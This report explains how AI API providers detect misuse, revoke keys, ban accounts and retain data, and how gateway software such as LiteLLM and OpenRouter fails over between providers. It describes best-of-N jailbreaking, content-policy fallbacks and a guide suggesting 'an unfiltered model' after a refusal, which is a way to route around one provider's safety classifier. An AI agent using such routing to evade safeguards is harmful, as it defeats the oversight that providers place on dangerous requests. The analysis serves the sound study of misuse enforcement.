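# How AI providers block misuse of their APIs, and what happens when workflows switch to another provider

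## Keys, accounts and the places where access can be blocked

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies develop such models and sell access to them through chat websites and through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. When a business uses an API to build a model into its own software, the model stays on the seller's computers.

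Because every request has to reach those computers, the provider of the model keeps some control over its use. To stop misuse, it can refuse a request, cancel a customer's credentials or close the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attempts at misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. But a customer's software can often send the same work to another company's model with little change, and some software switches automatically. A block may therefore end the misuse, slow it, or only move it to another account, provider or model, which is called displacement. The outcome depends largely on what the provider blocks, and a "ban" is only one of the possibilities.

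### The path of a request

An imaginary maker of garden tools exports to a dozen countries and translates its manuals with a small program on its own server. For each paragraph, the program sends the provider a request containing the name of a model, the text, an instruction to translate it, and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill and hold responsible. The provider checks the key, the state of the account and the amount of recent traffic. Safety classifiers, which are automated filters separate from the model's own judgement, screen for harmful requests and answers. The model writes the translation, and the provider returns it with a reference number. Anthropic includes such a number in every response so that its support staff can find the request later, according to its *Claude API errors*.

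A provider learns rather little from an API key alone. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* likens a key to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* explains that its older "standard" keys link each request to a project for billing but do not identify the caller. Google has been replacing them with authorisation keys, each tied to one identity in its cloud, and set September 2026 as the date from which its Gemini API would reject standard keys.

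The provider also has the customer record linked to the key. OpenAI calls account details, billing information and usage statistics "system data" and treats them separately from the content of requests. It also receives the network address each request comes from. OpenAI lets customers list the addresses from which their keys may work, and it rejects requests from countries it does not serve. While generating the answer, the provider's system also has the content itself, in this case the manual's paragraph and the translation.

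An API key doesn't identify the end user. If the tool maker puts its translator on a website for its dealers, the requests of a hundred people arrive under a single key. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for one end user, which the customer can scramble so that it doesn't reveal a name or email address. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one end user, and the other ninety-nine are less likely to lose access because of it.

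### Forms of block, from one request to a whole country

The narrowest measure is a request block, which refuses a single request while the account stays open. A firm that monitors only its error rate will miss some of these refusals, because Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds and only one returns an error. If a classifier intervenes while the model is answering, the program receives status code 200, which means success, along with a field that marks the response as a refusal and names a category such as "cyber". If the input fails a validation check, the program receives an error, code 400. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, and a translation program that doesn't check for refusals might print it in the manual.

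Nobody else in the firm notices a request block. The refusals continue until the program removes or rephrases the part of the conversation that set off the classifier. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs a further check, then either releases it or returns nothing. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, such a delay does not in itself mean that the company has found a violation. A customer whose legitimate requests keep failing can contact support with the reference number and a short description of the task.

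A rate limit caps how much an organisation may send in a given time. It exists largely to manage capacity, though Anthropic and OpenAI both say they also use it to prevent misuse. A program that exceeds the limit receives error code 429, often with the time to wait, and the limit then lifts by itself. A spending cap can produce the same code, but it blocks access until the month ends or someone adds credit or raises the cap. OpenAI counts traffic per organisation, not per user, so one runaway script can delay everyone's work.

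Revoking a key cancels that one key and stops every program that uses it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the program then receives code 401, but a mistyped key produces the same code, so the code alone does not show that the key was revoked. Google can be more explicit. A user in the forum thread *API key is leaked* quoted the message "Your API key was reported as leaked. Please use another API key." Leaks are a common reason for revocation, and in those cases the provider is protecting the customer. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, scans public projects for Anthropic's keys and reports any it finds to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

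Revoking a key permanently disables it but leaves the account open, so the owner can create another key within minutes. Anthropic advises customers to use separate keys for development, testing and live service, so that losing one key interrupts only one of these. A request resent with the revoked key will fail again. UC San Diego, which runs its own model service, tells programmers to retry after a 429 error or a server fault, but to retry after a 401 or 403 only once the request or their access has changed.

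OpenAI has several penalties that fall between cancelling a key and closing an account. It sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to that model. If the customer sends safety identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can instead block all later GPT-5 requests from a single user. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. It also asks the customer to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, because a new identifier would restore their access. The rules for hacking-related activity are milder. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the suspension is temporary, covers one user or the whole organisation, and can end before its seven days are up if an appeal to support succeeds.

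An account ban closes the account with all its keys, so every program and colleague using it loses access at once. Providers have published less about what customers see when this happens, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of error codes has an entry for a banned account. A milder measure at Microsoft gives some idea. In *OpenAI Access Blocked*, Nell (2025) was testing prompts on OpenAI models bought through Microsoft when every request began to fail. The requests returned a notice that Microsoft had temporarily blocked the "resource", the customer's whole installation of the service, over behaviour that might violate its content policy. The notice did not identify the behaviour, and Nell had to ask on a public forum what had caused the block and whether it would lift by itself. A banned customer can regain access only by persuading the provider to reverse the ban.

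Regional exclusion is the broadest block because it affects everyone in a place, whatever they send. OpenAI's API returns code 403 with a message that the country, region or territory is not supported. OpenAI offers only a link to further information for this error, while for most others it suggests a step the customer can take, such as creating a key or raising a limit.

### One model, several sellers

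Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. What each company sees depends on the contract. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles the customer's content, for direct sales, Microsoft's service, one of Google's two versions, and Claude Platform on AWS, which is one of Amazon's two services. The cloud company is the processor for Google's other version and for Amazon's other service, Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, each reply carries two reference numbers, one for Amazon's records and one for Anthropic's, and Amazon can hold the payment details while Anthropic receives the prompts. On Bedrock, Amazon also holds the stored prompts.

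When another company sells access to a model, the developer's filters carry over more readily than its records do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows its customers a sample refusal from Claude that cites Anthropic's own usage policy. But the seller issues the credentials, so if Anthropic bans a direct customer, the ban does not by itself cancel that customer's login at Amazon. The two companies would have to link the accounts before the ban could cover both.

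A gateway is software or a service that sits between an application and several model providers and chooses which provider gets each request. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, gives its customers one key for models from many developers. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes how it can pass a request to the next model on a list when the first one fails or refuses. If the gateway uses its own account with the developer, the developer's key check identifies the gateway, not the firm behind the request. Revoking the gateway's key would cut off all its customers. To stop just one, the developer needs either an identifier for that customer or the gateway's help.

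### Zero data retention

A provider can look for past misuse only in the data it has stored. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Because banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept this, the large providers offer approved customers zero data retention, under which they do not store prompts and answers once a request has been completed.

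Under zero data retention, classifiers still examine each request as it passes, and the provider still keeps some data. Anthropic keeps the classifier results and may hold a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. But the provider can no longer read ordinary traffic afterwards or compare one request with another.

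That loss became contentious in 2026, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of what checking requests one at a time would miss. OpenAI agreed about the problem, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different solution, in which the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under the customer's encryption keys. Automated software searches the content for patterns and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic has since developed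 a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts to the customer's staff.

Both designs recover the longer view, but they leave the evidence with the customer. OpenAI may have to decide whether to block access based on a category and a severity score, while under Anthropic's scheme the customer's own staff review the alert. This works well when a thief has stolen an honest bank's key, but less well when the customer is misusing the model.

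### Open-weight models

The controls described so far depend on the model running on a computer whose owner can refuse access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's servers. The developer issues no key, sees no prompts and has no account to close, so it cannot cut off access. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can block its own customers. But other companies can host the same model, so a blocked customer may find it elsewhere.

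### Content, credentials and actors

Blocks differ in reach and in whether they target a piece of content, a credential, or an actor (the person or group behind the requests). The tool maker could run into all three kinds without doing anything wrong.

Suppose one of its manuals, for a garden sprayer, warns which chemicals the owner must never mix. A classifier wrongly flags that paragraph as dangerous chemistry and blocks it, while the rest of the manual goes through. A new key would not help, because the block depends on the text rather than on who sent it.

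Next, a programmer at the firm publishes the translation program's code with the key still in it. The provider learns of the leak and revokes the key. This block targets a credential, so its effect is the reverse of the earlier one. Every translation stops, even if the text is harmless, and translation resumes once the firm uses a new key.

Suppose, finally, that a stranger had copied the key a week earlier and used it to write fraudulent emails. Revoking the key stops the stranger too, but only until they steal another. Closing the tool maker's account would be worse, because it would shut out the victim while the fraudster could carry on elsewhere. To stop the fraudster, the provider has to find out who was using the key. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, examine it, attribute it to someone "where the evidence allows",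 and then ban the accounts involved. These bans still apply to accounts, so they keep people out only as long as the provider can recognise them when they return.

Such recognition can also block the wrong person. In the forum post *Escalation Request*, a developer who had accidentally leaked a Google key said they deleted it and set up a new project with a new key, but the new project was blocked immediately with the message "Your project has been denied access. Please contact support." The developer guessed that Google had flagged the entire account.

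## How providers detect misuse and decide to cut off access

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. People could hardly have read the traffic behind that many bans. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, software does most of the searching and employees look at a small part of what it finds. The companies differ more in what they store, whose messages their staff may open, and how much warning they give customers before cutting off access.

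### Single requests

The first check runs while the customer waits for an answer. Microsoft screens prompts and answers for harmful content and filters them based on set thresholds. On Amazon's Bedrock, classifiers assign each text a type of harm and a level of confidence, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Someone then has to choose how confident a classifier must be before the provider acts against the customer.

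Automated detection works best on material that someone has already identified. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from these matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images.

Most other misuse has no such list. An attacker and a company's own security staff may use identical words to ask for help finding weak points in the company's network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic therefore splits hacking-related requests into two groups. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks work that it prohibits outright, such as developing ransomware. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, a verification programme lets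 defenders carry on.

### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to Axios a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation alone could be a student's homework. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic cites this technique as a reason for keeping data, because the attempt is far more obvious in the series than in any one prompt.

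To find such patterns, Microsoft runs algorithms that search for recurring content or behaviour, and may pull a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review if they find any. AI models do this review by default, and people join in where necessary. For one class of its own models, Google cuts logged text into "anonymized shingles", or short overlapping fragments, and analyses patterns of use. Comparing fragments is a standard way to find near-identical texts. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across their whole API account, according to its help page on appeals, so one careless project can count against a firm's other projects.

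An account's pattern of use can reveal misuse even when the content of its requests doesn't. Amazon's security service GuardDuty learns how each identity in a customer's cloud normally uses AI models and alerts the customer when that changes, since a thief may be using the credentials. AWS gives the alert a low severity by default, which seems sensible, as a new project would also change the pattern. Such signals matter most for stolen keys, because the thief's requests come from an account with a good record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks.

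Location is another signal, and Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported place among its grounds for a ban. Providers also hold billing records, but they disclose little on their monitoring pages about how they use payment details to find misuse. This may be deliberate, since offenders could learn from a published rule what to change.

Linking accounts is harder. According to Anthropic, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Someone who divides work among a pool of accounts can keep each one below the threshold for a warning. Safety identifiers address the opposite problem, in which many people use one account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how Vercel's gateway passes these identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They help only if the customer who supplies them is honest.

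### Tips from outside

Providers learn of some misuse only because someone else notices it. Anthropic's threat intelligence team uses partners' reports and public sources as well as its own detection tools. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source, for the services that the act covers.

An outside tip can have much larger effects than the loss of one account. On June 12, 2026, Amazon engineers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models to the US Commerce Department. Within hours, an export control directive took two of those models offline for every user, including those who had done nothing wrong. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned nineteen days later, on July 1, with a new classifier that blocks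 the technique. Anthropic had also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common framework for jailbreaks.

### Who may read the flagged messages

After software flags an account, an employee may check whether the flag was correct. Google's *Additional usage policies*, which cover its Gemini API, provide for manual review of projects that keep showing suspicious activity. Reviewers use written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's classification. At Microsoft, reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Once a manager approves access, they retrieve the text by request number from a secured workstation. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small group read such text and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

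How much a provider stores and reviews depends on the customer's contract. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts from customers on its standard online terms and have employees read them, but by default it exempts customers who have signed a master agreement. Microsoft accepts applications for "modified abuse monitoring" only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. Approval ends both data storage and human review for abuse monitoring. Microsoft may still check each message automatically as it passes through, and if those checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, it can restrict access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

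Confidentiality is a good reason for these exemptions, but it has little to do with the risk of misuse. Someone who steals an API key from an exempt bank is also covered by the bank's exemption. Anthropic argues for monitoring partly because some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, which it finds hard to detect without watching the traffic.

| Service | What the seller keeps for abuse monitoring | How long | Who can be exempt |
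|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Customers approved for zero data retention or modified monitoring |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | Customers who meet Google's conditions for zero data retention |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
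| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and the newer GPT models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Projects for which the developer approves zero data retention |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | Prompts and answers selected for human review | No period given | Customers approved for modified monitoring |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until the end of 2026 |
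| Anthropic directly, most capable models | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Customers whom Anthropic has told they are eligible |

The periods in the table range from 30 to 90 days, and the companies give little reason for choosing one over another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but gives no argument for 30 days in particular. An attacker who spreads the work over several months might outlast any of these periods.

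### What zero data retention and cloud resale hide

OpenAI's older checks under zero data retention judge each interaction separately, so the two conversations in Houze's example would probably pass. The newer designs leave the data with the customer, but they also give the customer more work. A regulated firm that chooses Anthropic's version has to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security notes.

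OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity". It can then store and read the messages that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to a customer such as a bank whose API key someone has stolen. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, the notice also warns them to stop or switch to another provider.

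Developers see less when a cloud company resells their models. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells on its own systems, which do not interact with OpenAI's services, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers. If OpenAI banned a fraudster from ChatGPT who then opened an account at Microsoft, OpenAI's investigators would not see the new prompts, and Microsoft's reviewers would not have the old ones unless OpenAI shared them.

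Amazon's rules have changed as the models have grown more capable. An earlier version of its Bedrock page described detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or answers, and added that Amazon might share anonymised classifier results with the developers. Under the newer text, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and allows its staff to read what the classifiers flag. Amazon does not pass the stored messages to the developer.

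The arrangement with Google is less clear. According to Google, customers who want Claude Fable 5 must enable sharing of their retained data with Anthropic, and both Google and the model developers run automated tools on logged data. According to Anthropic's help page, the data stays in Google's cloud. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there, but neither company says so explicitly.

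Even a provider that can see all activity on its own service sees only part of some operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the most detailed public report on misuse found by a provider. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations.

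Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that preparation was the most common use of AI, with 560 of the accounts (67.3%) using it for tasks such as writing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already broken into.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three factors: how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or possible impact. The researchers added these factors, rather than multiplying them as traditional formulas do, so that an account that had produced working malware but had no known victim would still score well above zero. They acknowledge that, as a result, a high score does not predict a successful attack. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to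 56% in the second.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. They also saw more accounts asking for help with work inside networks, which used to appear mainly among a small high-risk group, and this supports their view that behaviour changed too. But the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so improving those classifiers could change both which accounts entered the sample and how high they scored. The direction of the change is believable, but I would not rely on its exact size.

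The sample also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, which is the share of malicious accounts that were caught. The study covers only some of the accounts caught, because the researchers chose those with enough recorded detail to analyse, and nobody knows how many Anthropic missed. The 832 accounts in the study would be 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had been misusing Claude for hacking that year, but less than 1% if there had been 100,000.

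The 67.3% figure has a similar weakness. If Anthropic's classifiers recognise requests for malware more easily than other misuse, malware writers will be overrepresented in the sample. The sample is also small compared with the company's other enforcement. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans for all reasons in the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* counted 1.45 million in the second half.

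Technical skill and the number of techniques an account used were poor signals for detectors to use in identifying dangerous accounts. Both correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It differed from them in the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

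Anthropic used these results to update its classifiers and extend its "probes", which detect signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. It is also developing signals to detect attacks that a model runs largely by itself, which the MITRE catalogue does not yet describe.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for something rare. In a made-up example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious accounts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate).

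The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts, which is about 10,000. Only about one in twelve flagged accounts is malicious, so a provider that banned them all would ban about eleven innocent customers for each malicious one.

If the provider raises the classifier's threshold for flagging an account, it flags fewer innocent accounts but misses more malicious ones. Suppose the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and the sensitivity to 60%. The provider then flags about 1,000 innocent accounts and 600 malicious ones, so most flags are still wrong, and it misses 400 malicious accounts instead of 100.

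Human review helps more. If reviewers in the first version of the example confirm 90% of the malicious accounts and mistakenly confirm 2% of the innocent ones, the provider would ban 810 offenders and about 200 innocent customers, so four out of five bans would be correct. But at fifteen minutes per account, the review would take about 2,700 hours, and it is possible only if the provider has kept content for the reviewers to read.

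A provider can also wait for a second flag before acting. If the classifier's errors were random, it would flag only about ten innocent accounts twice, compared with 810 malicious ones. This is one argument for OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, which depend on repeated violations. In practice the errors are not random. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses may trigger the classifier every working day. Repeated flags make such a customer look more suspicious, and only a human reviewer or an earlier check of who the customer is can correct the mistake.

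### Penalties in steps

A mild first response makes sense because many flags are wrong, and a needless ban can stop an honest customer's business when a warning would have taken only a few minutes of their time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* relays Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. If the true figure was anywhere near that, most of the people affected were surely harmless, but they still got an answer and kept their accounts. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after users objected to not knowing, Anthropic agreed to tell them when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

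When Google sees possible misuse of the Gemini API, it first emails the customer to understand what they are doing. It may then temporarily limit their use, and after that temporarily suspend their access. As a last resort, for serious violations, Google may permanently close access to the API and to its other services. Amazon also begins with an email asking for information, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so an honest firm could lose access because nobody reads the mailbox it registered.

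OpenAI has a week-long warning period for GPT-5 and also reserves the right to block the whole account. Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban users, and it can pause an organisation while leaving its members' own accounts in good standing.

Warning customers before cutting them off gives honest ones time to explain themselves, but it also lets dishonest ones copy their work and set up elsewhere. The right delay between warning and cutoff therefore depends on the harm. A week is reasonable for a dubious chemistry question but far too long for an attack in progress.

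### Appeals and wrongful bans

Appeals are the last chance to correct a mistake. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which goes to the company's safeguards team. Under OpenAI's new system for zero data retention, OpenAI cannot see the messages that led to a penalty. Customers can investigate in their own records and choose what to show OpenAI, which lets an innocent customer clear its name but also allows a guilty one to withhold evidence.

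In the first half of 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) had reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The ratio of appeals to bans hardly changed, at about 3.5% in the later period, but the success rate of appeals rose from about 4% to nearly 11%. This rise may mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes or that it was correcting more of them.

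The reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans, but this is not an error rate, because it leaves out wrongly banned people who move to another company's model instead of appealing. Anthropic also does not break the total down by reason, so a ban for opening an account in an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for writing ransomware.

One of the best-documented mistakes affected Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, in April 2026. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote on X that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's accounts without warning or explanation. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that employees lost access to important workflows and data. Anthropic's notice, which NDTV quoted, attributed the ban to "a high volume of signals"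 that violated its usage policy and said the company had reviewed them. The notice did not name the rule Belo was accused of breaking.

Anthropic later restored the accounts and treated the ban as a false positive. If the notice was accurate, a review had failed to catch the mistake. Review helps only when the reviewer has enough context to recognize the software's errors. The only way to appeal was through an online form, and Tom's Hardware found many other users complaining that they had been filling it in for months without result.

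Publicity seems to speed up reinstatement. In the same month, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent software OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI. Tiny Core Studios' *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026) reports that he regained access within hours, after his post about the suspension went viral. An Anthropic engineer replied to the post that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

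Molina's conclusion was "never put all your eggs in one basket". A second provider lets a business that depends on a model keep operating after a wrongful ban, but it also lets a rightly banned customer carry on.

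## How gateway software switches between providers

If a business has accounts at two providers, gateway software can detect when one stops answering and send the business's work to the other within seconds. Gateway makers sell this mainly as protection against outages, but a gateway can also switch after a provider refuses a request on safety grounds.

### From a failed request to another model's answer

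LiteLLM is gateway software that a company can run on its own servers, with its own key for each provider. Suppose the maker of garden tools sends its translation requests through LiteLLM, and the first provider returns an error instead of a paragraph in Portuguese.

Providers report the same problem in different ways, so LiteLLM first sorts their errors into a common set of types, listed in its *Exception Mapping*. A rejected key becomes an authentication error, and too much traffic becomes a rate-limit error. Inputs that are too long and content that breaks the provider's policy each have their own type, but both carry code 400 (bad request), so software can't tell them apart by the code alone.

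Next, LiteLLM retries the same model, up to the limit the customer has set. If a model keeps failing, LiteLLM can stop using it for a while (30 seconds in one sample set-up). When the retries run out, LiteLLM sends the request to the next model on a list the customer has written and continues down the list until a model responds or none remain.

LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes three kinds of fallback, and a customer can write a different list of backup models for each. A content-policy fallback applies when a provider rejects the content. A context-window fallback applies when the input is too long for the model, and a general fallback covers all other errors, such as rate limits. In LiteLLM's example of a content-policy fallback, if an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud rejects the content, the request goes to a Claude model at Anthropic.

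Once a model answers, LiteLLM returns the answer to the program and adds a row to its spending log. The row records the model that served the request, the model the program originally asked for, and the number of fallbacks in between. These entries don't give the reason for a switch, so an auditor could not tell from them whether a provider had been busy or had refused to help with malware.

OpenRouter, the commercial gateway, follows similar steps but separates two kinds of switch. The first is between the companies that host a model, of which there are often several. If one fails, OpenRouter automatically tries another by default. It puts any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds at the back of the queue and favours the cheaper of the others, weighting each by one divided by the square of its price. In OpenRouter's example, host A charges $1 per million tokens (fragments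 of words), B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has recently had outages. A has a weight of 1 and C a weight of 1/9, so OpenRouter is about nine times as likely to try A first as it is to try C first. It tries B last, although B is cheaper than C.

Switching to a different model is optional. Once a customer turns it on, any error can trigger it by default, including a moderation flag. OpenRouter's response includes the name of the model that answered, and OpenRouter charges that model's price. In its reliability guide, OpenRouter suggests trying "an unfiltered model" after a moderation refusal, and lists such refusals in the same table as dropped connections, as faults to recover from. It also says customers can be "aggressive with fallbacks" because it charges only for the attempt that succeeds, although some users have reported exceptions.

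### Which reasons should carry over

A gateway may switch providers because of an outage, a rate limit, an overlong input, a revoked key or a policy refusal. An outage has nothing to do with the request, so the next provider doesn't need to know about it. If the input was too long, the next model only has to accept more text.

Switching providers after reaching a rate limit is usually harmless, but providers set these limits partly to prevent misuse. An attacker using the best-of-N technique sends many variants of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. If the attacker reaches the first provider's limit and a gateway sends the remaining variants to a second, each provider sees only some of them and may not recognise the attack.

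A revoked key is harder to interpret. The July 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* gives missing, invalid and revoked keys the same error type, much as the providers' own codes do, although a typing mistake, a leak and a ban call for different responses. Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks, switches to its backup immediately after such an error. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* correctly explains that there is "no point retrying". If the provider revoked the key because of a theft, however, the owner needs to know, and an automatic switch can hide the problem by letting the work continue. If the provider banned the owner for misuse, the software may switch to another company before anyone reads the email about the ban.

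A policy refusal has the strongest case for carrying over to the next provider, because it concerns the content of the request, which stays the same. A request for ransomware is just as dangerous at the second company. But one provider's refusal shouldn't always bind the others, because companies have different rules and their classifiers make mistakes. Some refusals also protect the provider's business. One of the refusal categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. A rival has no obvious reason to enforce that rule. Passing on the refusal's category would be more useful than passing on only the fact that the request was refused, since a refusal could concern anything from a bioweapon to a commercial restriction.

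### Refusals that look like answers

A gateway generally uses the codes and labelled fields in a response to decide whether to switch providers, without judging what the text means. It therefore treats a refusal written in ordinary prose as a completed answer and delivers it. OpenRouter warns customers that fallback does not catch bad responses that are not errors, and advises them to check answers themselves when correctness matters.

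Refusals from Anthropic's classifiers are different because they are labeled. The October 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* says that such a refusal "is not an error", but OpenRouter may still try another model if no output has reached the customer. Once part of an answer has arrived, OpenRouter stops switching because the customer's program already has text from the first model.

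The label helps honest developers explain a refusal to their users or correct a clumsy prompt. It also lets a gateway detect the refusal and switch providers automatically. Refusals that the model writes in prose are harder to detect automatically, so a gateway can more easily route around a provider's classifier than around the model's own refusals. A gateway maker could add its own classifier to recognise refusals in prose, but this would add delay and cost, and the classifier would make mistakes, for instance when a user has asked the model to draft a letter of refusal.

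### What the second provider receives

After a refusal, the gateway converts the customer's original request to the second provider's format and sends it with a key for that provider. The refusal goes to the gateway and isn't added to the conversation, so the second provider receives what looks like a new request from an account that may have no earlier violations there.

Switching providers can also lose some of the first model's reasoning. Many models reason in a hidden or encrypted passage before answering, and programs send these passages back with each new message so the model can continue its reasoning. A different provider cannot decrypt them. LiteLLM removes what the new model cannot read, keeping a readable summary for one of the two formats it describes and dropping the whole passage for the other. This prevents the request from failing, but if the first model had noted that the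 user's story was inconsistent, the second might have to detect the inconsistency again.

The first provider also cannot tell from its own records whether the customer gave up after a refusal or the request went to a competitor. In both cases, it sees a refused request and nothing after it.

### Anthropic's fallback to its own models

Anthropic's fallback, by contrast, runs only when a safety classifier has declined a request, and it retries that request on another Claude model. If there is an outage, a rate limit or a server fault, the customer receives the error. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the switch happens by default in the company's apps, but API customers have to turn it on.

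Retrying a refused request on a weaker model can make sense because a stronger model can give an attacker more uplift, meaning extra harm compared with what the attacker could do without it. Anthropic therefore puts stricter safeguards on its Fable models than on the less capable Opus models. A question that it considers too risky for Fable may be acceptable for Opus, which has its own safety systems and can also refuse. Some categories of request have no fallback. The table shows how Anthropic handles four kinds of refused Fable request and whether it charges for a refusal that arrives before any output.

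| What the classifier flagged | Model that may answer instead | Charge for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking techniques | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

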